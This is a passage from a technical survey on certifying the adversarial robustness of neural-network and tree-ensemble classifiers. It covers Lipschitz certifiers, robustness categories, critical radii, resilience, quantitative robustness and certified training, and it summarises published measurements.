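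The certifier uses Lipschitz bounds, which limit how fast the difference between two scores can change as the input moves. If label 7 leads label 2 by 3 points and the bound for that pair is 8, moving the input by 0.3 can reduce the lead by at most 2.4, so label 2 can't overtake label 7. The program calculates the bounds once for each network, then repeats this comparison for every rival label, which takes about 8 milliseconds per output.

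Tobler and colleagues began with an earlier, unverified certifier by Leino and co-authors and found three flaws in it:

- An error in the calculation of the Lipschitz bounds made them far too small for networks with small weights. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which hardly affects its real sensitivity. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of the test images were both correctly classified and robust at ε = 1.58. An attack found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images it had certified.
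- The certifier accepted any output in which all the scores were equal. An attacker who knows the network's weights can search for an input with such an output and obtain a certificate for any ε, even though the labels are tied.
- Rounding could turn the Lipschitz bound into zero when weights were tiny. A bound of zero implies that the scores never change, so it allows the certifier to accept almost anything.

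The older certifier's method also had a weakness, because it used an iteration that approaches the answer from below to estimate how much each layer can stretch a vector. If the iteration stops early, the bound is too low and the certifier may certify an unstable input. Tobler and colleagues use an iteration that approaches from above, so stopping early only makes the certifier more conservative. Their program also stores numbers as exact fractions, which removes rounding errors from the certification routine.

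The extra safety barely reduced precision. On an MNIST network trained for this kind of certification, with ε = 0.3, the verified program certified 95.74% of the test images as stable and the older one 95.76%. Attacks changed the label of enough other images to show that at most about 97.5% were stable, so the true figure lies within a range of 1.72 percentage points.

Some certified outputs are stable but wrong. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.25, the program certified its output for 83.65% of the images, but only 79.54% were both certified and correctly classified. The other 4.11% were certified but misclassified, so they are vulnerable.

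The guarantee covers only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, and only perturbations measured by Euclidean distance. Under this measure, ε = 0.3 allows a change of only about 0.011 per pixel if all 784 MNIST pixels change equally. The proof assumes some standard mathematical facts, and Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that some floating-point issues remain. The certifier never searches for counterexamples, so every output it does not certify is undecided.

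Accuracy is also a problem on harder images. On CIFAR-10, the network classified only 57.7% of the images correctly, and 35.95% were both classified correctly and certified at ε = 0.141. Computing tight bounds for CIFAR-10 also took hours. The method works well only on networks trained for it, and proving the certifier's code correct doesn't make a network easier to certify.

### Categories based on search effort

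Some studies assign categories by attack alone. *Evaluating the Robustness of Deep-Learning Algorithm-Selection Models by Evolving Adversarial Instances* (Hart, Renau and colleagues, 2024) tests networks that read a list of item sizes and predict which of two simple methods will pack the items into bins better. Each size is a whole number from 20 to 100, and a perturbation may change it by at most 1.

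Hart and colleagues tried 500 random perturbations on each instance that the networks classified correctly. If any led to a misclassification, they called the instance "fragile". They then ran an evolutionary search on the rest, which keeps the more promising perturbations and recombines them, with 50 candidates in each of 500 generations. They repeated the search 10 times. They called an instance "perturbable" if this search succeeded and "robust" if it failed.

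| | 120-item instances | 250-item instances |
|---|---|---|
| "Fragile": random search succeeded | 55.7% | 97.3% |
| "Perturbable": only evolutionary search succeeded | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| "Robust": neither succeeded | 29.5% | 1.2% |

The distinction between "fragile" and "perturbable" is useful because it shows how easily someone could find a failure by chance. The four-way scheme lacks this distinction, and one counterexample makes a correctly classified input fragile under that scheme, however long the search took.

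The study also counts some failures in which the network's answer never changes. A perturbation can change which packing method is better, making the network's original answer wrong if the network keeps it. When the evolutionary search started from its heavier initial perturbations, every misclassified copy was of this kind in 61% of the 120-item instances where the search succeeded. These copies show that the network missed a change in the correct answer, but they aren't counterexamples to stability.

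The label "robust" means only that two searches failed. With three choices for each of 120 items, there are up to 3¹²⁰ perturbations, about 10⁵⁷, and ten runs of the evolutionary search evaluate about 250,000 of them. When the search began with fewer changes to the items, the number of 120-item instances on which it succeeded fell from 293 to 251, so at least 42 instances would have changed from "perturbable" to "robust" because of the search setting alone.

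These instances belong in the undecided column of the table of verdicts. Once the cases where only the correct answer changed are excluded, the searches give a lower limit on how many instances are unstable, but they can't prove that any instance is stable. All 206 planted inputs in *SoundnessBench* are fragile, even though they survived far heavier attacks than these.

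## How the category depends on the perturbation and the test point

An input has a category only relative to a perturbation set. The same image can be robust when each pixel may change by up to 0.01 and fragile when each may change by up to 0.1. As this limit, ε, grows, inputs can move between categories in only one direction, so one number per input is enough to determine its category at every ε.

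### What happens as ε grows

Take two sizes, ε₁ and ε₂, with ε₁ the smaller. Any input within ε₁ of x is also within ε₂ of x, so the smaller perturbation set lies inside the larger one. Two things follow:

- If the network gives the same label throughout the larger set, it also does so throughout the smaller one. Stability at ε₂ therefore implies stability at ε₁.
- A counterexample in the smaller set also belongs to the larger one. Instability at ε₁ therefore implies instability at ε₂.

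Correctness depends only on x and its true label, so changing ε can't affect it. As ε grows, the only possible changes are from robust to fragile and from vulnerable to broken. Over a test set, robustness can therefore only fall or stay the same, and because accuracy is fixed, fragility rises by the same amount that robustness falls. At ε = 0 the perturbation set contains only x, so every input with a single top label is either robust or vulnerable.

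The proof uses only the fact that one set contains the other, so it also applies to rotations, shifts or changes of lighting. It doesn't apply to sets that merely overlap, such as all rotations of up to 5 degrees and all brightness shifts of up to 0.1. An image may be robust to either of these and fragile to the other.

### The critical radius

Because stability never returns once it is lost, each input has only one critical radius r(x), where its classification first stops being stable. In a ReLU network the margin is zero there, and a tie counts as instability. The category at any ε is therefore:

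- robust if the input is correct and r(x) > ε
- fragile if the input is correct and r(x) ≤ ε
- vulnerable if the input is incorrect and r(x) > ε
- broken if the input is incorrect and r(x) ≤ ε

Two lists of radii, one for the correct inputs and one for the incorrect ones, thus give all four shares at every ε. Suppose a test set has eight correct inputs, with radii 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.20, and two incorrect ones, with radii 0.005 and 0.03. The shares are:

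| ε | Robust | Fragile | Vulnerable | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.015 | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.04 | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 80% | 0% | 20% |

The incorrect inputs in this example have small radii, as they did on average in the networks that Liu and colleagues measured for their run-time check. When incorrect inputs have small radii, the vulnerable share shrinks faster than the robust share as ε grows. A low vulnerable share may then be due more to the chosen ε than to the network.

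### Robustness distributions

Bosman and colleagues call the distribution of critical radii over a set of inputs a robustness distribution. They measured it for 12 fully connected ReLU networks trained on MNIST, with test accuracies from 75.7% to 99.6%. For each network they used only the correctly classified images among the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, so their distributions give the robust and fragile shares at every ε but not the vulnerable and broken shares.

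The search for each radius was over 200 perturbation sizes, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. Binary search needs few queries because a proof at one size also holds for every smaller size, and a counterexample also holds for every larger one. Eight queries would be enough if each returned an answer, but some exceeded the one-hour limit or ran out of memory.

Bosman and colleagues ran several queries at once and cancelled any that another query's answer had made unnecessary. Running two at a time cut the average search from 9,781 seconds to 6,717. Running eight cut it to 4,433 seconds but used more than twice as much processor time as running two. When queries just above the largest perturbation size proved robust went unanswered, the researchers recorded that size as the radius. This happened in 61 of 2,301 searches, so some of the recorded radii are too low.

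Radii varied widely within each network. The network with the highest mean radius on test images averaged 0.068, but its least stable image had a radius of about 0.003. For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve and a few radii are much larger than the rest. Liu and colleagues had earlier reported that some networks' radii looked normally distributed.

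The log-normal finding is weaker than it sounds because it rests on fewer than 100 images for most networks, and the fit no longer passed the statistical test when Bosman and colleagues tried 400 images on five of the networks. They attribute this to how the test behaves on large samples and to the rounding of radii to fixed steps. Rounding may well contribute, but a larger sample also makes a real departure from the log-normal distribution easier to detect. The curve is best treated as an approximation, especially for the smallest radii, which matter most for safety.

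Their case against choosing a single ε is stronger. These are the robust shares of the correctly classified training images for two of the networks:

| ε | relu_4_1024 | net |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 93% | 100% |
| 0.04 | 66% | 49% |

A study that tested only perturbations of size 0.012, a common choice, would rank net as more robust than relu_4_1024, and one that tested only 0.04 would rank them the other way round. The ranking still reverses when misclassified images are counted. Of the 100 images, relu_4_1024 classified 93 correctly and net classified 99. Out of all 100, about 86 are robust for relu_4_1024 and about 99 for net at the smaller size, compared with about 61 and about 49 at the larger.

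The share of inputs that are robust at one perturbation size also doesn't show how close those inputs are to failing. Two networks can both be 90% robust at 0.012, with most robustness radii just above 0.012 in one and above 0.05 in the other. If an application fixes the perturbation size, its designers still need the share at that size. In most image benchmarks no application determines the size, so the whole curve of robust share against perturbation size is more informative.

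The category depends on both the image and the network. Bosman and colleagues ranked the images by radius for each network and compared the rankings, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. Some images therefore tend to have smaller radii on most networks, but at the same ε an image can easily be fragile for one network and robust for another.

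Adversarial training can shift the whole distribution of radii. For relu_4_1024, training on PGD attacks raised the mean radius on training images from 0.073 to 0.290, while test accuracy fell from 94.1% to 78.2%. The radii of images that were already stable also grew, which the share of robust images at one small ε would not have shown.

For networks that are harder to verify, the search often leaves a wide gap between the largest perturbation size proved robust and the smallest with a known counterexample. The input is undecided at any ε inside that gap. On a convolutional traffic-sign network trained with PGD, the gap averaged 0.048, or about 12 intensity levels in an 8-bit image, and every test image had unanswered queries. On a fully connected CIFAR-10 network trained the same way, 62% of the images had no answered queries. Bosman and colleagues draw no general conclusions from the distributions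 for these networks.

### Noise, brightness and contrast

The kind of change matters as well as its size. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* compares three kinds on a prototype Airbus network with about 8,000 ReLUs, which classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly. Each image has 32 × 32 grey pixels. The perturbation sets are:

- Noise: each pixel may change independently by at most ε.
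- Brightness: all pixels shift by the same amount b, which is at most β in either direction.
- Contrast: each pixel's distance from a fixed mean brightness of 0.2585 is multiplied by the same factor c, which lies within γ of 1.

Most verifiers take a box of inputs, as in the noise case. To model brightness changes, the researchers put an extra layer in front of the network that adds one new input, b, to every pixel. The query then fixes the pixels and lets b range from −β to β. If the pixels may also vary by up to ε, the same construction covers noise and brightness together.

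For contrast changes, c is the only input and the image's pixel values become weights, so each image needs its own modified network. This construction can't include noise because the network would then have to multiply c by pixels that also vary, and the verifier handles only linear operations.

Testing noise and brightness together, with five values of ε and six of β, gave a grid of 30 combinations per image. Monotonicity applies along both axes. A counterexample at ε = 0.05 and β = 0.2 also refutes stability at ε = 0.05 and β = 0.3, and a proof at ε = 0.1 and β = 0.2 covers every combination in which neither value is larger. The search follows the border between the proved and refuted parts of the grid, and each result determines the remaining results in a row or column.

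The researchers called Marabou 13,231 times for the 1,097 images whose analysis finished in time, or about 12 times per image. They deduced the other 59% of the results. For contrast perturbations, a binary search over nine values of γ let them deduce 62%. Deducing results did not reduce precision, because every deduced result follows logically from one that Marabou returned.

The network was much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast, which had similar effects. Part of this result was certain in advance, because a brightness shift of at most β changes no pixel by more than β. The noise set of size β therefore contains every such shift, so an image that is robust to noise of a given size cannot be fragile to brightness shifts of the same size.

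The same holds for contrast after a change of scale. A pixel can be at most 0.7415 away from the mean, so a contrast change of γ moves it by at most about 0.74γ, and the noise set of that size contains the contrast set. The measurements are therefore useful for showing how much larger a brightness or contrast change the network tolerates compared with noise, rather than which of the three is worst.

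The runway study describes the result as reassuring because weather and lighting are hard to predict, while engineers can reduce some camera noise. That is reasonable for brightness and contrast. But the low robustness to noise applies to the worst possible noise pattern, so it doesn't show that the network would misclassify an ordinary grainy picture.

### Are the counterexamples genuine?

A counterexample proves that the network's label changes, but treating the change as a fault assumes that the original input's true label still applies. An altered image may now look like a different digit, or the altered input may be one that never occurs in use, like some of the histograms in the satellite study by Longuet and colleagues.

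Neither objection changes which inputs are stable, but both affect what we can conclude from fragility. If the true class changes inside the perturbation set, as in Zhang and colleagues' striped example, fragility is the correct outcome. Such a change is more likely with a larger ε. It should be unusual at the ε values common for MNIST, since even the closest test images are much further apart than that. The likely exceptions are images that were already ambiguous.

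*False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to separate genuine counterexamples from doubtful ones. It defines an oracle, in effect a domain expert, that gives each image a set of acceptable labels. A counterexample is genuine if the network's answer is not among the acceptable labels for the altered image. In one example, the network reads an altered 0 as a 6. The altered image does look like a 6, so the paper doesn't count this as an error.

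Nobody can inspect thousands of counterexamples by hand, so other networks took the expert's place. For MNIST there were nine, and a label was accepted if at least three of them gave it. For CIFAR-10 there were 13, and a label needed four votes. The property was then changed to require that the verified network's answer stay among the labels the group accepts for the original picture. If the group accepts a picture as both 4 and 9, the network's answer may switch between those two.

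*Relaxing Local Robustness* proposed a related property called affinity robustness. It requires the network's top few labels to stay the same throughout the set and to belong to a single group that an expert has approved.

Afzal and colleagues checked the results by hand for one MNIST network at ε = 0.03. Their counts for 993 images come out as follows:

| | Standard property | New property |
|---|---|---|
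| Proved | 294 | 307 |
| Refuted, genuine counterexample | 616 | 660 |
| Refuted, doubtful counterexample | 79 | 22 |
| Undecided | 4 | 4 |

Under the standard property, 79 of 695 counterexamples (11.4%) were doubtful. Afzal and colleagues give 12.86%, but that doesn't fit their figure of 88.63% for genuine counterexamples. With the automatic method, their headline rates of doubtful counterexamples are 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10, but each comes from a single network and ε. Pooling all the settings they tested gives 5.7% for MNIST and 3.4% for CIFAR-10.

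The new property removed most of the doubtful counterexamples but changed few verdicts. The number of doubtful counterexamples fell by 57, while the number of genuine ones rose by 44 and only 13 more images were proved robust. In most of these cases, the verifier found a genuine counterexample when it could no longer use a doubtful one. Even if none of the 22 images that still had a doubtful counterexample had a genuine one, the standard property would have wrongly counted only 35 of the 993 images as not robust. The objection is sound, but it accounts for very little of the instability measured on this network.

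The group of networks is also imperfect at identifying doubtful counterexamples. It found only 35 of the 79 that a person considered doubtful, and it wrongly classed 13 others as doubtful. A further problem is that the new property fixes the acceptable labels using the original picture. If that picture could be a 4 or a 9, the property allows the network to label an altered copy 9 even when the alteration has made it clearly a 4. It also allows a stable answer of 9 when the recorded label is 4, so a result under this property can't be placed in the four-way table without a separate check of correctness.

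### Resilience and the choice of test points

The share of test inputs in each category also depends on where those inputs lie. *Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a small decision tree and two sets of ten test points. The points in one set lie close to those in the other, and the tree classifies nine correctly in each set. But seven points are robust in the first set and only four in the second, because more points in the second set lie near a threshold.

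They propose a stricter property, which they call resilience. It starts from a neighbourhood N(x) of inputs that could plausibly have been drawn instead of x:

**A classifier is resilient at x if it is robust at x and stable at every z in N(x).**

The neighbours only have to be stable, because nobody knows their true labels. In the ten-point example, both test sets have a resilience of 40%.

For many perturbation sets, resilience is equivalent to robustness on a larger set. For example, if a perturbation may change each coordinate by up to ε, and the neighbours are the points within ρ of x in every coordinate, then x is resilient exactly when it is robust at ε + ρ. To see this, suppose all the neighbours are stable, and walk from x to any neighbour z in steps that change each coordinate by at most ε. The label can't change along the way, because each step stays inside the perturbation set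 of a stable point. For the same reason, it can't change on a last step from z to a perturbed copy of z. These walks reach every point within ε + ρ of x in every coordinate, so the label is the same throughout that larger box. Conversely, if the label is the same throughout the box, x and all its neighbours are stable.

For a neural network with such sets, an ordinary verifier can check resilience with a single query at ε + ρ. The difference between robustness and resilience is the share of correctly classified inputs whose critical radii are greater than ε and at most ε + ρ. A robustness distribution already contains this information.

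Calzavara and colleagues verify resilience differently, by first working out where a tree classifier is stable, without using any test data, and then checking whether the whole neighbourhood of each robust test input lies in the stable region. A 2021 preprint of the paper gives an example of a tree that first tests whether x₁ ≤ 10. If so, it outputs +1 when x₂ ≤ 5 and −1 otherwise. If not, the threshold for x₂ is 8 instead of 5. An attacker may change x₁ or x₂, but not both, by at most 1.

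The analysis follows each branch and records which inputs can cross a threshold. When x₁ ≤ 10, inputs with x₂ between 4 and 6 can cross the x₂ threshold at 5. When x₁ > 10, inputs with x₂ between 7 and 9 can cross the x₂ threshold at 8. Inputs with x₁ between 9 and 11 and x₂ between 5 and 8 can change label by crossing the x₁ threshold at 10. All other inputs are stable.

For an ensemble, the method combines the strips of the individual trees and repeatedly splits those that remain unclear. It may stop early and treat unclear regions as unstable, so its figure is a lower limit on stability. Computing the stable region took seconds for an ensemble of nine trees and about 16 minutes for one of 17 trees, but this has to be done only once for each model.

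The experiments covered four datasets, with inputs scaled to run from 0 to 1 and an attacker who could change one feature. Calzavara and colleagues also made 100 shifted test sets by moving every test input to a random neighbour. An input that fails in any of these sets can't be resilient, which gives an upper limit. For ordinary models, with neighbours between 0.01 and 0.05 away depending on the dataset, the results include:

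| Dataset and model | Robustness | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, 7 trees | 64.9% | 62.3% to 63.6% |
| Cod-RNA, 7 trees | 68.6% | 61.2% to 64.0% |
| Breast cancer, 7 trees | 92.6% | 88.1% to 92.6% |
| Sensorless, 7 trees | 98.5% | 91.2% to 93.5% |
| Sensorless, 1 tree of depth 5 | 93.3% | 39.9% to 40.1% |

The gap between robustness and resilience was often about 6 percentage points and occasionally very large. In the single tree for the sensorless dataset, more than half of the test inputs were robust but had an unstable point close by. Training for robustness didn't always remove the gap. One breast-cancer tree trained that way was robust on 94.1% of test inputs, but the analysis could prove resilience on only 79.3%.

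Resilience guarantees that small shifts in the test inputs can't reduce the stable share below a known level. Calzavara and colleagues acknowledge that the result still depends on the test set, because inputs may also lie just inside or outside the larger box. The guarantee doesn't cover a new sample, which would contain different patients or handwriting rather than slightly shifted copies of the same inputs.

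The percentage of inputs found robust also varies from one random sample to another. If 60% of 100 randomly drawn inputs are robust, the standard error is about 4.9 percentage points, and with 10,000 inputs it is about 0.5. The diabetes test set has only about 154 inputs, so its standard error is nearly 4 points. Across the 100 shifted diabetes sets with the widest spread, robustness ranged from 63.0% to 70.1%, so a new sample could easily change the figure by as much as the shifts did. In the MNIST study, Bosman and colleagues compared their 100 training images with 400 others on five networks and found no significant difference between the distributions of radii.

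### How much of the perturbation set changes label

One counterexample makes a correct input fragile, whether it is the only one or whether half the perturbation set gets the wrong label. Downing (2023), in *Quantitative Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, measures the difference as

quantitative robustness = (size of the part of the set that keeps the original label) / (size of the whole set).

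The size of the set is the number of points in it if it is finite and its volume if it is continuous. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024) uses a similar measure under random noise. It gives the example of two inputs, one where 99% of the surrounding points keep the right label and one where only 1% do. Both inputs count as unstable under a yes-or-no verdict, although a random disturbance would rarely affect the first and nearly always affect the second.

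The earlier two-input network, whose critical radius at (0, 0) is 0.5, shows how the proportion can vary. Its label changes where x₁ and x₂ are more than 1 apart. For ε between 0.5 and 1, and beyond, this happens in two triangles at opposite corners of the square, each with two sides of length 2ε − 1. Together they make up (2ε − 1)² / 4ε² of the square:

| ε | Share of the set with a changed label |
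|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 2.8% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 56% |

If the network's label at (0, 0) is correct, the input is fragile in the last three rows, but to very different degrees.

The proportion grows with ε here, but it can also shrink. Suppose a classifier on a line labels inputs between 1 and 1.1 as B and all others as A. The input 0 is unstable from ε = 1 onwards. About 4.5% of its perturbation set gets the label B at ε = 1.1, but only 2.5% does at ε = 2. Unlike the category, the proportion is not monotonic in ε, so measuring it at one ε doesn't determine its value at another.

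Proportions are most useful for accidental disturbances. Downing also links a larger share of changed labels to greater susceptibility to attack, but this link is looser because attackers don't choose points at random. Han and colleagues note that the ease of finding a failure also depends on the search method, and they recommend their measure mainly for understanding and debugging models.

Many fragile images may have a quantitative robustness indistinguishable from 100%, because random noise usually changes a network's scores far less than the worst perturbation of the same size, as in the earlier weighted sum. Downing notes that sampling works on very large networks but does not easily distinguish fully robust regions from almost fully robust ones, while exact symbolic methods are hard to scale.

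Her own tool counts failures in networks that use low-precision numbers, where each perturbation set is finite. It follows every possible path through the network's calculations and counts the inputs that change the label. Tests on networks with 20 to 70 internal nodes compared the tool with running individual inputs for the same length of time. The tool did better in more than half of the cases, either by giving an exact count or by finding more failures.

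Han and colleagues avoid most of the sampling by approximating the network with a linear function near the input. With two labels and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the probability of keeping the label is then

Φ( margin / (σ × length of the margin's gradient) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a margin of 2, a gradient of length 4 and σ = 0.25, this gives Φ(2), or 97.7%. With more labels, noise can lift two rivals above the original label at once, and adding their separate probabilities would count those cases twice. The method therefore uses a joint normal distribution over all the rivals, which for MNIST has nine dimensions instead of the image's 784. Direct sampling needed about 10,000 noisy copies of each image to settle.

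The formula is exact for linear classifiers, and for networks its error grows with σ and the curvature of the decision boundary. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so even an input with a large critical radius can receive noise beyond it. A probability below 100% therefore doesn't by itself show that the input is fragile at any particular ε.

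## What has been measured on trained models

### Random forests and boosted trees

Ranzato and Zanella published the first count of all four categories in the 2020 paper that named them. They ran silva on random forests, whose trees are trained separately, using the 10,000 MNIST test images and allowing each pixel to change by at most one grey level out of 255. The table below shows the results for five of the forests. The last two columns are ratios of values in the other columns.

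| Trees | Depth | Accuracy | Robust | Fragile | Vulnerable | Broken | Correct answers that are unstable | Errors that are unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 76.1% | 18.0% | 58.1% | 2.2% | 21.7% | 76% | 91% |
| 25 | 5 | 85.6% | 19.2% | 66.4% | 0.5% | 13.9% | 78% | 97% |
| 50 | 5 | 85.4% | 23.6% | 61.7% | 0.6% | 14.0% | 72% | 96% |
| 25 | 25 | 96.2% | 39.3% | 56.8% | 0.1% | 3.7% | 59% | 97% |
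| 25 | 50 | 96.2% | 36.2% | 60.0% | 0.1% | 3.6% | 62% | 97% |

In every row, wrong answers are unstable more often than correct ones. In the forest with 25 trees of depth 25, a change of one grey level can alter 59% of the correct answers and about 97% of the wrong ones. Wrong answers therefore seem to lie close to a decision boundary more often than correct ones.

Only about 6% of this forest's unstable answers are errors, because the forest classifies far more images correctly than incorrectly. A run-time stability check would accept its answers on 39.4% of the test images, and more than 99% of those answers would be right. But the check would also reject correct answers on 56.8% of the test images.

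Ranzato and Zanella observe that the broken share settles at about 3.5% in larger forests. This mostly reflects the error rate, since almost every misclassified input is broken.

Two models can have nearly the same accuracy but different stability. The forests in the table chose their splits by entropy, a measure of how mixed the labels are on each side of a split. The one with 25 trees of depth 25 was 96.2% accurate, and 39.4% of its answers were stable. A forest of the same size that used the Gini index, another such measure, was 96.1% accurate, but only 31.8% of its answers were stable.

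Gradient boosting made a much larger difference. It adds trees one at a time, and each new tree concentrates on the errors of the earlier ones. Subtracting robustness from accuracy gives the fragile share of each model:

| Model, all trees of depth 10 | Accuracy | Robust | Fragile | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 25 trees | 94.1% | 24.2% | 69.9% | 5.9% |
| Random forest, 50 trees | 94.4% | 30.2% | 64.2% | 5.6% |
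| Boosted ensemble, 50 trees | 95.6% | 94.0% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Boosted ensemble, 100 trees | 96.2% | 93.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% |

The smaller forest and the smaller boosted ensemble differ by 1.5 points in accuracy and by nearly 70 points in robustness. Another verifier, VoTE, found a similar robustness gap between models trained with the same settings, with 25.7% of the images robust for the forest and 92.4% for the boosted ensemble, so the gap isn't an artefact of silva.

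The advantage of the boosting program, CatBoost, may come partly from having fewer thresholds. CatBoost applies the same test across a whole level of a tree, so a tree of depth 10 contains at most 10 different tests, while an ordinary tree of that depth can contain 1,023. With fewer thresholds, a change of one grey level has fewer chances to send an image down a different branch. Ranzato and Zanella didn't test this explanation, and it can't be complete, because the advantage disappeared on their other dataset.

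Each input in that dataset, Sensorless, consists of 48 measurements of the current in an electric motor and has one of 11 labels. Each measurement could change by 1% of its range. A forest of 35 trees of depth 10 was 99.7% accurate, with 26.2% of the inputs robust and 73.4% fragile. A boosted ensemble of 30 trees of depth 7 was 99.1% accurate, with 13.7% robust and 85.3% fragile. The forest with the highest robustness, 34.4%, was only 89.8% accurate. For every model, at most 0.8% of the inputs were vulnerable, so stable errors were rare here too.

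The same researchers then used silva during training. In an illustration from their genetic training paper, two trees each classify 100 points in a square correctly. The ordinary tree cuts two extra regions into one class's territory to capture two stray points. The genetically trained tree captures them without those cuts, and its robustness is 94% instead of 87%. Since both trees are 100% accurate, the fragile share falls from 13% to 6%. On real datasets, Ranzato and Zanella report an average gain of 54.3 percentage points in robustness over ordinary forests, with a loss of 1.8 points in accuracy.

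### From published accuracies to categories

Papers on neural networks rarely count the four categories. They usually report clean accuracy, accuracy under attack, and certified accuracy, which is the share of inputs for which a verifier has proved that the network gives the true label throughout the perturbation set. If all three describe the same network, inputs and perturbation set, they convert as follows:

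proved robust = certified accuracy

proved fragile = clean accuracy − accuracy under attack

undecided = accuracy under attack − certified accuracy

misclassified = 100% − clean accuracy

The second line assumes that the attack never corrects an error by accident. If it sometimes does, the proved fragile share is slightly too low and the undecided share is slightly too high.

Three networks from earlier sections show how much the converted shares can vary: the MNIST network that BaVerLy settled completely, the standard CIFAR-10 network that Tao and colleagues attacked, and the CIFAR-10 network that Tobler and colleagues trained for their verified certifier, which never searches for counterexamples.

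| Network | Perturbation | Proved robust | Proved fragile | Undecided | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 per pixel | 69% | 19% | 0% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 8/255 per colour value | 0% | 94.38% | 0% | 5.62% |
| CIFAR-10, trained for certification | Euclidean distance 0.141 | 35.95% | 0% | 21.75% | 42.30% |

Like any result that refers only to the true label, the three accuracies can't divide the last column into vulnerable and broken inputs.

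The undecided share also depends on the verifier. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues report that robust accuracy on one of their MNIST networks is at most 48%. On that network, linear relaxation certified 14% of the inputs, leaving 34% undecided. Semidefinite programming certified 22%, leaving 26%, and the two together certified 36%, leaving 12%.

The two verifiers certified almost entirely different inputs, since 14 and 22 add up to 36. The semidefinite programming solver often failed to converge, and a researcher who had run only that verifier would have had no reason to suspect that it was missing the easier inputs.

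### Certified training

Networks that were never trained for verification tend to be hard to certify. Certified training addresses this by making a verifier's bound part of what the training minimises. The earlier two-input network, with its smallest margin of 1 − 2ε at the input (0, 0), shows the difference between this and other kinds of training. With two labels, the usual cross-entropy loss is

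loss = ln(1 + e^(−margin)),

which is small when the true label wins by a wide margin. If label 0 is correct and ε = 0.4, the loss depends on which margin goes into the formula:

| Training method | Margin used | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | at the unperturbed input | 1 | 0.31 |
| Adversarial | at the worst point an attack finds | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Certified, with intervals | the interval lower bound | −0.6 | 1.04 |

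The true worst-case loss is 0.60. The adversarial loss is a lower bound on this value, because an attack may miss the worst point, and the interval loss is an upper bound. If training reduces the interval loss enough, the interval bound on the margin becomes positive, which proves the input robust with little computation.

Training with intervals, the loosest bounds, surprisingly produces better networks than training with tighter relaxations. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites two explanations from earlier work: tighter relaxations make the training objective less continuous and harder to optimise, and training with intervals changes the network so that its interval bounds become tighter.

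Pure interval training restricts the network heavily and costs accuracy, so recent methods mix it with adversarial training. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

α × interval loss + (1 − α) × adversarial loss.

With α = 0.5, the loss in the example is 0.82. Another method, SABR, computes intervals only for a small box inside the perturbation set, around a point found by an attack. Neither loss is a guaranteed upper bound any more, but this does no harm because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

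Melis and colleagues replace the adversarial part with a comparison to a "teacher", a network of the same design that is already adversarially trained. The new network learns to give attacked images the probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered ones. They report that this raises certified accuracy by up to 5.40 points over a method that copies the teacher's internal features.

Certified training can greatly reduce accuracy. The two CIFAR-10 networks in the table of converted results have accuracies of 94.38% and 57.7%, a gap of almost 37 points. Certified training isn't responsible for the whole gap, since the networks also differ in design. Their perturbation sets differ too, so the table doesn't show how much accuracy is lost for a fixed amount of robustness. But according to Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, networks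 with certified training generally do far worse on clean data than conventionally trained ones.

Each method has settings, such as α, that move a network along this trade-off. Suppose one setting gives 80% clean and 60% certified accuracy, and another gives 72% and 64%. The first network misclassifies 20% of its inputs and has 20% fragile or undecided, while the second misclassifies 28% and has 8% fragile or undecided. Neither is better on both measures, so if a paper reports one setting per method, the differences it finds may reflect its authors' preferred settings as much as the methods.

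Kaulen and colleagues used an automated search to find the full range of best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy for each method. For many methods, they found settings that beat the published results on both measures, which suggests that earlier researchers hadn't tuned them fully. After equal tuning, recent progress looked much smaller than the original papers had claimed, especially for larger perturbations. SABR generally did best where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger certified accuracy.

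### The effect of the random seed

Training starts from random weights, and the seed that generates them can change certified accuracy enormously. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds. All of them had conventional training and an accuracy close to 99.47%. The verifier α,β-CROWN then had five minutes for each of 100 test images:

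| ε | Average share proved stable | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

With so few errors, nearly all the images proved stable must also be robust. At ε = 0.007, the remaining images, about 45%, are fragile or undecided. The average falls by 59 points between the smallest and largest ε in the table.

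The experiment was repeated with images of the Martian surface, which the networks classified by whether they showed frost. Training stopped at an accuracy of 84%, so a stable answer could be wrong and therefore not robust. At ε = 0.0003, α,β-CROWN proved 77.3% of the answers stable on average. If accuracy on the verified images was also 84%, between 61.3% and 77.3% of them were proven robust, and up to 16% may have been vulnerable.

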